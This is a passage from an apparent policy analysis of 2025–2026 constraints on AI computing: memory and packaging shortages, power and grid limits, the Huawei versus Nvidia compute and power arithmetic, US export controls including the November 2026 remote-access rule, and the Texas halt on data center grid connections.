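Buyers' behavior is better evidence. All three HBM manufacturers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

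The processors themselves were less of a problem in 2025. AI used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic, according to Epoch AI, so AI chip designers could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They had no comparable supply of memory or packaging to bid for.

If factories were making as many AI chips as the memory supply allowed, buyers' lack of electricity wasn't reducing production. It could still reduce computing, but only by leaving delivered chips idle.

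### The case against a power limit

In December 2025 Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued in an Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky acknowledged in July 2026 that AI companies had been held up by grid connections, but thought the power supply would probably keep up with demand. Even if it does, a delay of a few months matters because AI computing is growing so fast.

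Patel agreed that power and data centers had been a major bottleneck, but said in March 2026 that the limit was moving back to chips. His reason was that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center can take less than one. Memory manufacturers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so he expected no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028.

Patel and CSIS disagree about power supply, not about how many data centers companies want. CSIS based its outlook on SemiAnalysis data showing that over 80 GW of US data center capacity could open by 2030. It called the power industry's ability to serve that capacity the biggest risk to the forecast, while Patel thinks the industry will find a way to serve it.

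He has some strong evidence that chips were scarce in early 2026. AI labs were signing contracts to rent H100s for two to three more years at up to $2.40 an hour. Many people had expected the rent to fall from about $2 toward $1 as newer chips arrived in large numbers. An H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, and owners could profit at these rents because customers couldn't get enough of the newer chips.

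Google had a similar problem. Patel said the company couldn't get enough of its own AI chips, called TPUs, to fill its powered data center space, and had to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. TSMC had told Google it could supply perhaps 5 to 10 percent more in 2026. But in the same interview, Patel said data center delays had kept several cloud companies, including Google, from delivering all the capacity they had promised, so one company can be short of chips at some sites and of finished, powered buildings at others.

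His forecast for the end of the decade is weaker. By 2028 or 2029, he expects the limit to be ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. He starts with 1 GW of Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation at the time, which need about 55,000 of the most advanced logic wafers:

55,000 wafers × 20 EUV exposures = 1.1 million exposures

Memory and the remaining logic bring the total to about 2 million. A machine can expose 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

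75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. ASML was making about 70 machines a year, and he thinks it could make a little over 100 a year by 2030, when the world would have about 700 in total. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could supply 200 GW of new chips every year.

That ceiling is ten times the roughly 20 GW he expected the United States to add in 2026. Even if AI got only a quarter of the machines' output, that would be 50 GW of chips a year, which would need 60 to 65 GW of new power including cooling and other losses. EUV machines can't be the limit unless companies can supply power to new sites at that rate.

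Patel believes they can. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, whose data center orders total hundreds of gigawatts, and he expects on-site plants to supply about half of new capacity by the end of the decade. He also thinks that enough batteries and rarely used power plants could free up 20 percent of the US grid for data centers, or about 200 GW. The Duke study's highest estimate is 126 GW. The generator orders also still have to be filled, and Patel himself calls the supply of electricians and other workers a "humongous" constraint.

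RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimates that a combination of reforms could make 92 to 297 GW of US capacity available by 2030. The top of that range would support Patel's view, but the bottom is only about 23 GW a year over four years. Other new customers would also want some of that capacity.

### 2026: shortages of both

In May 2026 Epoch AI warned of a "compute crunch". Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Running a large open model, they could have generated 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, while demand at current prices might have been 200 million to 4 billion. But demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply, and Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours.

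The crunch would look the same to Anthropic's customers whether chips or power were short, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of a chip shortage. Epoch AI's researchers counted every GB200 and GB300 sold and calculated what the chips could produce if all of them were running, but didn't estimate how many had power. Their figures support the claim that computing was becoming scarce, but don't show why.

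Meanwhile, data centers kept falling behind schedule. Nearly half of the 12 GW of capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, mainly for lack of power equipment, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, an analysis from DRI, a research institute at New York University.

Subtracting 6 GW from the world's AI computing on that basis would be a mistake, because a project that slips from October to March isn't lost, and some of the delayed buildings were probably for ordinary cloud services. Developers' schedules are also an unreliable baseline, since Burke estimates that 50 to 60 percent of projects will miss theirs. The 12 GW is well below Patel's 20 GW for the same year, so the two figures must measure different things. Power shortages were delaying parts of the expansion but hadn't stopped it. US spending on data center construction reached $49.5 billion through April, nearly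 four times the pace of a year earlier.

Chip deliveries were also still rising in the autumn. According to Epoch AI, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, twice that of the TPUs it shipped in the second. Buyers presumably expected to have somewhere to run them, but Nadella presumably had too, and shipment figures don't show whether a chip went straight into service or into storage.

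The International Energy Agency's November 2026 World Energy Outlook lists grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory among the limits on data center growth. Both sides of the dispute can cite that list. The shortages can all exist at once because they hold up different projects.

Most likely, memory and packaging limited how many AI chips the world could make in 2026, while power and construction determined where the chips ran and how soon. Waiting for power still reduced the amount of computing in use at any given moment. If the average new chip waited an extra month for electricity, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing was idle, and if it waited three months, about a quarter was. The true figure could also fall outside that range. Power would be the main limit on growth if the wait were getting steadily longer, but there is no good evidence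 of that for the world as a whole.

If new memory factories open on the schedule Patel expects, chips will become easier to get around the time S&P Global expects the US power crunch to be worst, in 2028 and 2029. Power could then limit total AI computing more clearly than it did in 2025, unless companies install on-site generation much faster than they have so far.

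## What a power limit does to export controls on chips

A shortage of electricity in the United States and its allies could weaken US export controls on chips in three ways. China has plenty of electricity, so it might make up for worse chips by running more of them. American companies that can't get power at home might build in countries where the US government has less control over who uses the chips. And chip sellers can argue that there is no point in keeping chips at home if there isn't enough power to run them.

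### How much power China needs to make up for worse chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips to work on one task. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 GPUs in a single rack. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares the two systems using estimates from SemiAnalysis.

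| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing | 300 petaFLOPS | 180 petaFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaFLOPS | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

The Huawei system does more computing in total, but it needs 2.3 times as much power for each operation. (Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the penalty at 2.5.) Suppose an American company runs 1 GW of Nvidia racks, not counting cooling, and a Chinese company wants to match it:

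1,000,000 kW ÷ 145 kW ≈ 6,900 racks

6,900 × 180 petaFLOPS ≈ 1.24 million petaFLOPS

1.24 million ÷ 300 ≈ 4,140 Huawei systems

4,140 × 559 kW ≈ 2.3 GW

The Chinese company needs an extra 1.3 GW. That could take most of a decade to arrange in Northern Virginia, but it is tiny compared with what China builds. China's National Energy Administration reported about 3,350 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2024, up 14.6 percent from a year earlier, which means the country added roughly 430 GW in one year. The US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6 GW of additions in the United States.

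More than 80 percent of China's new capacity was wind and solar, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's lead. If Chinese plants got the same credit for dependability that PJM gives American ones, the year's additions would supply about 120 GW at peak demand, still more than twice the rated capacity that the United States added. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024.

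Patel and colleagues conclude that China's AI industry is constrained only by chips, not by power. A national power surplus doesn't guarantee a grid connection at any particular site, but a country that builds this much generating capacity can usually find sites for a few gigawatts of data centers.

### Power cannot replace chips that nobody made

The 4,140 Huawei systems in the example contain 1.6 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips of several types in 2026. Together those chips would have the computing capacity of 880,000 H100s, so Huawei's whole output for the year would match only about 700 MW of those Nvidia racks.

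Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the share at 4 percent for 2026, even assuming a more generous two million Huawei chips, and forecasts 2 percent for 2027.

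Chip supply limits China far more than electricity does. At the CloudMatrix's rate of about 1.46 kilowatts per chip, all of Huawei's 2026 chips would draw 2.2 gigawatts before cooling. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 29 million Ascend 910Cs and 42 gigawatts. China added ten times that much generating capacity in 2024, but Huawei can make only about a twentieth of the chips needed.

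Huawei's main problem is memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would soon be able to make enough processors. High-bandwidth memory is much harder to get. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. About half of Huawei's chips this year will have slower memory instead, and only about 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

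If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the gap would be much wider:

gap in computing = gap in usable memory × gap in computing per gigabyte of memory

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia could produce about 200 times as much computing as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. China's memory factories are expanding quickly, which shrinks the first factor, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which raises the second. More electricity wouldn't change either factor.

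Even large-scale memory smuggling would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, no more than 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

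These comparisons use theoretical arithmetic performance. Huawei looks better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating answers to users. Nvidia's projected advantage in 2028 is 32-fold by that measure, instead of 100-fold. Huawei looks worse in training, where its software is immature. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but went back to Nvidia. Substituting Huawei's chips for Nvidia's should therefore work better for running models than for training them.

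China also gets computing power from companies other than Huawei. Cambricon, Alibaba and others design AI chips, though they compete with Huawei for Chinese memory, and Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips that they bought legally or smuggled. If China had 10 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025, it started 2026 with about 1.5 million. Huawei's production would raise that to 2.4 million, while Nvidia alone would add 23 million to the world's total. On this rough tally, which leaves out imports and smaller chipmakers, China's share would fall to about 6 percent.

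China's share of the world's AI computing has been larger than its share of chip production, with foreign chips making up the difference. How well the controls work therefore depends heavily on enforcement.

### Does less computing mean worse AI?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that China has a big advantage in energy. But in *Why America Wins*, it argues that the need for energy is "downstream of the need for AI chips", and that the United States could probably find enough power for 2027 and 2028. It adds that the argument depends on timing, and that China would be in a stronger position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

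Graylin takes the opposite view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank to two or three months while the controls tightened. China also builds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, installs more than half of the world's industrial robots, and has many of the most popular open models. He argues that denying China chips can't offset these strengths and encourages it to develop its own.

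His evidence is better on capability than on computing, and none of it suggests that electricity has substituted for chips. Chinese companies have mostly kept up by using fewer chips well and by learning from American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at whether a company with a tenth of its rival's computing can compete this way. Training on a stronger model's outputs can probably cut the computing needed several-fold, but not tenfold, and the better-equipped company can use most of the other methods too.

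The controls limit China's computing however much power it has, but they limit the quality of its AI less. A company with less computing can still train a good model, even if it can't serve as many users or run as many experiments.

### When data centers move to the power

Power shortages in the United States can also undermine chip controls by pushing data centers abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. In their model, a year's delay reduces the value of a US data center by $543 million, or about 5 percent, and doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. They estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

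The UAE ranks first and the United States second. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. But the ranking depends on small differences. The UAE is worth only 3.5 percent more to an investor than the United States, mainly because of a two-month lead that is well within the model's uncertainty. A 5 percent rise in revenue would matter more than twice as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the trends more than any single figure.

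The Gulf's plans are much larger than the capacity due to open there so far. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42. The campus is to include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data center for OpenAI. The data center's first 200 MW, which were due in 2026, would be 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity.

The US government also kept control of the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. At OpenAI's Abilene campus, about 100,000 chips of the previous version drew a little over 200 MW. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would need around 70 MW, less than 2 percent of the power planned for its Abu Dhabi campus. American cloud companies can get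 separate licenses for their own sites there, but a Gulf state with gigawatts of power still can't use it for advanced AI unless Washington approves the chips.

Export controls still work when AI data centers move to the Gulf, but the host government gains bargaining power. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the UAE can tax them, regulate them and, in a serious dispute, threaten to shut them off. The US can withhold further shipments but can't easily take back chips already delivered.

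It also can't protect them as well. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and Iran publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million. In their model, a short war that delays projects by six months, raises construction costs by 10 percent and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment puts the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States. If the delay is a year and the added costs double, the UAE falls 7.8 percent behind and ranks sixth.

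Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, and his coauthors would rather the overflow went to other democracies. They argue that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that the countries that host it will have a say in which safety tests and uses of AI are acceptable. They recommend that democracies speed up permits and grid connections, fast-track each other's investments, and share safety research and incident reports. They advise against subsidies because AI companies are already rich. They also want to change where data centers are built without speeding up the total buildout.

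Spreading chips among a coalition of allies would suit export controls well, because allied governments are more likely to enforce the same rules and no single host would have much leverage over the rest. But many of these allies are short of electricity too. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers appear to have less computing power combined than one campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, India would rise to second place if it could build a year faster, but a developer who needs electricity in 2028 can't wait to see whether India speeds up.

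### The argument for selling chips that have no power

When Satya Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft might end up with chips in inventory, he gave exporters a natural argument. If American companies can't plug in all their chips, selling the surplus to China earns American companies money without reducing computing in the United States. Nvidia has long made a more general version of this case. In 2025 it opposed a bill that would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, and said its foreign sales didn't deprive American customers. Nvidia knows its orders better than anyone, but it also had a financial interest in making those sales.

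US policy has since moved partway toward this view. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began deciding case by case. Exporters must certify, among other things, that supply in the United States is sufficient, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A US power shortage could make this easier to certify, because companies without the electricity to run more chips order fewer of them.

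But "surplus" is a misleading word for chips waiting for power. A chip that lasts five years and waits three months loses about 5 percent of its working life, and somewhat more of its value, since it earns the most when it is new. If its owner sells it to China, the United States loses all the computing the chip would have done. It would make more sense to sell it to an American company that has power, or to install it in Norway.

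The argument also fails if chips are scarce worldwide, as they probably were in 2026. An H200 made for a Chinese customer uses memory and packaging that could have gone into a chip for someone else. Nvidia has the world's largest allocation of high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI reports that it is cutting the memory in next year's flagship GPU because of high costs and limited supply.

If memory becomes plentiful in 2028 while American power remains short, the argument for exporting chips will get stronger. Even then, it would show only that exports take little computing away from the United States. The chips would still add to China's computing, which the controls are meant to prevent.

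China may not want the chips. Graylin notes that Beijing requires Chinese companies to get approval before buying H200s, and that remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested none had been sold by spring 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them, either by renting time on chips in Malaysia over the internet or by buying them there through a subsidiary. The law on subsidiaries became unclear after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licenses. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, told exporters that they still needed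 a license to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went.

Companies that could not buy advanced AI chips could still rent computing power from data centers that had them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Anyone who exports advanced AI chips to a data center now needs a license if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center also needs a license if it takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing future chip supplies.

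Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Those chips would need only about 1.3 MW of facility power. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover almost any serious training project, even at a site far too small to stand out by its electricity use. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among several buildings, because the rule counts the combined computing of data centers that share a workload over a network.

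The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies based in the United States can send chips to their own data centers in those countries without a license if the exporter reports it. An American company that builds a data center in Malaysia to get electricity can therefore supply it with chips without a license, while a local company with the same access to electricity needs one.

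On paper, the rule closes the biggest gap that relocation opens. Without it, every data center that left a crowded American grid for a country with spare power could have rented its chips to a Chinese company. Enforcing the rule will be harder than stopping a shipment at a border. A data center operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and a Chinese company can hide behind a local partner. The company might also rent fewer than 760 chips at each of many unconnected sites. This would be little use for training a large model, which needs fast links between the chips, but could work for answering users' requests.

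It is too early to see results. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster thinks some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be contested.

### What American data centers buy from China

China has some leverage over the US power supply. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and many critical parts come from China, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Uncertainty about tariffs on those parts has lengthened the already long waits for transformers.

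The dependence on Chinese batteries is probably greater. According to the International Energy Agency, China makes more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide. It also dominates production of lithium iron phosphate batteries, the cheap type used in most new grid storage. On-site gas plants and flexible data centers often need batteries, so a company trying to avoid a slow grid connection may become more dependent on China.

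Beijing has shown it is willing to use this position. In October 2025 it announced export licensing for some lithium batteries and for the graphite and other materials used in them, then suspended the measure in November as part of a trade truce. The battery controls applied only to cells with unusually high energy for their weight, so they would not have covered ordinary grid batteries, but the controls on materials could have affected manufacturers in other countries.

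An embargo on electrical equipment would still give China less leverage than chip controls give the United States. Factories in Europe, South Korea and the United States make transformers, and South Korea and Japan make batteries. They could not replace Chinese supplies quickly, but buyers could pay more or wait. No country outside the group that controls advanced chipmaking offers China a substitute for TSMC's factories or ASML's machines. As with chip controls, equipment already in use would keep working, so an embargo would slow new data centers without shutting down existing ones.

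In the Carnegie model, a missing part that delays a 100 MW site by a year costs the site's owner $543 million, however cheap the part is. Because the data center boom depends on speed, a supplier that can cause delays could easily hurt it, which gives Washington a reason to expect retaliation when it tightens chip controls.

### When controlling chips still controls computing

Chip controls limit a country's computing as long as it can't make, smuggle or rent enough chips to use the power it has. China is in this position now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that neither electricity nor land will keep it from using all the chips its factories are likely to make. Each chip China is denied therefore reduces its computing, so the controls work better against a country with abundant electricity than against one where chips would sit idle waiting for a power connection.

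American power shortages matter more for the size of the US lead. In 2025, the United States had about five times as much AI computing as China, measured by installed chips. If every new American chip waited three months for power, leaving about 26 percent of American chips idle, the lead in running chips would shrink to 3.7 to 1, assuming China could run all of its own. This would happen even though the export controls had worked as designed and China had gained no computing. The lead would disappear only if about 80 percent of American chips were idle.

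The situation could change in the 2030s. If Chinese factories can make tens of millions of chips by then, a system that uses 2.3 times as much power per operation will inconvenience China but not seriously hold it back. The United States could then no longer limit China's computing by withholding chips, and US computing would depend on how much power the country had connected.

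## How governments have restricted electricity for data centers

On August 3, 2026, Texas stopped approving grid connections for large data centers. At the time, its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for about 474 GW of new demand, more than five times the most its grid has ever supplied. Ireland and Singapore had restricted data centers years earlier, and a growing number of American counties and cities were doing so too. Officials in these places worried mostly about electricity bills, blackouts and water rather than AI, but their restrictions are the best available evidence on whether a government can slow computing by withholding power.

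### What Texas required before the halt

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, sets rules for new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of their grid connection, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request they have made elsewhere in the state. The law lets utilities cut off running data centers that connected after 2025, but only in the few hours when supply is so short that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has to order blackouts. ERCOT can also tell the owners to run their backup generators.

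In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, approved a plan to study the backlog of requests together instead of one at a time, starting with a round ERCOT calls "Batch Zero". The queue then stood at 438 GW, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026), and it grew by another 36 GW in the six weeks before the halt. About 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that ERCOT estimated that up to 200 GW could qualify for Batch Zero and that 65 GW was the most likely amount to be built by 2032.

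Texas Governor Greg Abbott was still courting the data center industry in November 2025, but in June 2026 he asked the legislature to regulate it. According to The Real Deal (2026), he proposed that data centers pay for their own grid connections, reuse their cooling water and lose tax exemptions that the state comptroller expects to cost $3.2 billion in sales tax. The utility commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, replied on July 17 that his agency would need new powers to regulate the industry more fully, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The legislature was not due to meet until January 2027, but the commission and the grid operator, ERCOT, could stop granting approvals before then.

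### The August halt

Abbott ordered Gleeson and ERCOT's president in a letter to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more move forward, as Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) explains. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study the same day. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more final approval to start drawing power.

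The order left many large electricity users unaffected. The law firm Linklaters notes that data centers already operating could continue, and TechSpot points out that projects with their own power plants didn't need ERCOT's approval. ERCOT (2026) told the utility commission that factories and other large customers could still connect, as could data centers and mines between 25 and 75 MW, whose connections local utilities approve. In April there had been 157 of these data centers and mines, with a total demand of 8,766 MW.

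The halt most affected 17 projects that had passed every other ERCOT check and were due to start drawing power before the end of 2026. Their demand was due to rise to 6,608 MW over about five years. ERCOT continued some of the engineering work for later projects. It got permission to include up to 23 projects due in the first half of 2027 in its stability studies without waiting for their final classification. These studies test how the grid responds to new plants and customers. Without that permission, the projects would have missed their dates no matter how quickly the audit ended.

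ERCOT is auditing whether each project meets the conditions for Batch Zero. Depending on how advanced a developer says its project is, the developer may have to confirm that it has ordered equipment with long lead times, signed a construction contract and found a customer for the computing. ERCOT can ask for purchase orders and bank statements, and can inspect sites where developers have requested power before April 2027. Developers who fail the audit or don't respond lose their place. This could remove many of the speculative requests that make the 474 GW figure hard to interpret.

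Many developers seem not to have been ready anyway. ERCOT had reviewed 290 computer models of how projects' equipment would behave on the grid and found only 18 percent acceptable at first. Some of the delay that developers blame on the halt might therefore have happened without it.

A second review covers projects as small as 25 MW and includes their water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbors. Neither review tests how much power the grid can deliver. The Batch Zero study was meant to do that, and ERCOT was due to finish it by April 9, 2027. ERCOT vice president Chad Seely told regulators in August that ERCOT would miss that date and had no new one, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Nguyen reports in *Public Utility Commission of Texas Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Deadline Extensions* that the utility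 commission unanimously extended several earlier deadlines.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $300,000 per megawatt (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs about $5.4 million per megawatt. BloombergNEF's figure is low even allowing for a shorter pause, probably because most of the 49.8 GW was still years from opening, when a delay costs much less.

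### Closing the off-grid route

On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data centers. "Data centers must pay their own way, protect our grid and water," he wrote, as quoted in Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). TCEQ issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater runoff from construction sites. A developer with its own gas turbines can run without power from the ERCOT grid, but it still needs an air permit. Abbott also told other state agencies not to proceed with data center approvals. RGV Business Journal's *Abbott freezes all state permits for data centers* (2026) says the freeze closes the main loophole in the August order, and lists a $4 billion campus under construction near Harlingen among the projects at risk.

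TCEQ had trouble carrying out the order. In October two environmental groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that the agency was still approving some construction permits for data centers. TCEQ then suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and made applicants file on paper, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). An agency that normally approves routine permits automatically may need weeks to identify the ones for data centers.

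On November 3, Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep data center approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Her campaign had demanded a pause in July, before Abbott ordered one (*Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). The result can't be credited to data centers, but appearing too lenient toward them was clearly a political risk.

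Ten days after the election, Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and TCEQ started processing permits again. Abbott's September letter had said the pause would last until ERCOT completed its review, and ERCOT had not yet published that review. ERCOT had received answers from 93 percent of 465 projects and considered that enough for a meaningful analysis. Public Citizen complained that TCEQ had resumed without explaining how it would use the findings.

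In early December, the grid approvals were still on hold. ERCOT was due to file both reports on December 10, and the utility commission was due to discuss them on December 17. Developers could get Texas permits for gas turbines but not large grid connections, which encouraged them to build the on-site plants that many residents objected to. Hinojosa takes office in January. The legislature's regular session lasts 140 days, so if she keeps her promise, the pause could continue until the end of May or later.

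### How much computing the Texas halt delayed

From August 3 to December 17 is about four and a half months. During that time the halt mainly affected the 17 projects that were ready for power. Suppose each would have started drawing a fifth of its eventual demand on the first day of the halt:

6,608 MW ÷ 5 ≈ 1,320 MW

1,320 MW ÷ 1,750 W ≈ 755,000 H100 chips

That is about 4 percent of the 30 GW that the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the late-2026 total. Even this estimate is probably too high, because some of the projects were due later in the year and the 17 may include cryptocurrency mines. Owners could also have installed some of their chips in other states.

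Texas has shown that a governor can stop connections within a day, but it is not yet clear whether the halt will reduce the amount of computing in the state in 2030. If the Batch Zero study finishes six months late, projects that depend on its results could open six months late too, unless they were also waiting for transformers or turbines. But the audit might speed up the study by removing projects that were never going to be built.

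### Whether data centers raise other customers' bills

Abbott's demand that data centers "pay their own way" assumes that other customers are now paying for them. Whether this is true depends on how much new equipment a data center needs. Take a utility that spends $1 billion a year on its plants and lines and sells 10 TWh, so that these costs add 10 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A 114 MW data center then adds 1 TWh of sales:

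with enough spare capacity: $1.0 billion ÷ 11 TWh = 9.1 cents

with $200 million a year of new equipment: $1.2 billion ÷ 11 TWh = 10.9 cents

If everyone pays the same rate, the data center lowers other customers' bills in the first case and raises them in the second. Their bills stay the same if the new equipment costs $100 million a year.

In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found evidence of the first case. They compared changes in retail electricity prices across US states from 2019 to 2024, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of growing demand from other causes, such as wildfire costs and rooftop solar policies. States where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. However, the study covers demand growth from all customers, not just data centers, and mostly describes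 a period when many grids had spare capacity.

PJM's market monitor recalculated the results of PJM's capacity auctions without actual and forecast data center demand. It attributed about $23 billion, roughly half of the total cost of the three auctions covering June 2025 to May 2028, to data centers. The method probably overstates their effect somewhat, because it assumes the supply of power plants would have been the same without them. Lower prices might have led some owners to close old plants.

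The two findings are compatible. The higher capacity prices took effect only in June 2025, after the period the Berkeley study covered, and a sharp increase in one region can be hard to see in a state average. Capacity payments are also only part of a household's bill. The market monitor's result is a good reason for PJM's customers to worry, but it has little bearing on Texas, which has no capacity auction and where transmission is the more obvious cost. In the week before the halt, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and a senior state senator urged regulators to reject $33 billion of proposed high-voltage lines that would serve data centers as well as the oil and gas industry.

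The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that using a lot of electricity is not in itself a policy problem. The example above supports that view on bills. The utility could charge the data center for the $200 million of equipment, which would leave other customers no financial reason to object. A ban would also protect them from that cost, but it would keep out a customer that could have lowered their bills.

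Higher charges for data centers work less well where money can't buy new supply in time, as in PJM. A data center there that pays its full share still makes the grid less reliable for its neighbors, unless it agrees to switch off during shortages. Electricity prices also don't settle disputes over water. A temporary limit on connections can therefore make sense even to someone who accepts ITIF's argument, provided the government uses the time to add supply or change the terms of connection.

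### Ireland and Singapore

Ireland's electricity regulator restricted data centers because it was worried about running out of power. In November 2021, when data centers used about 14 percent of the country's electricity, it told grid companies to consider each new applicant's location, whether it could cut its use on request, and whether it would bring generation or storage to match its demand. This wasn't formally a ban, but the grid operator, EirGrid, saw so little spare capacity around Dublin that developers there generally could not expect new connections until 2028.

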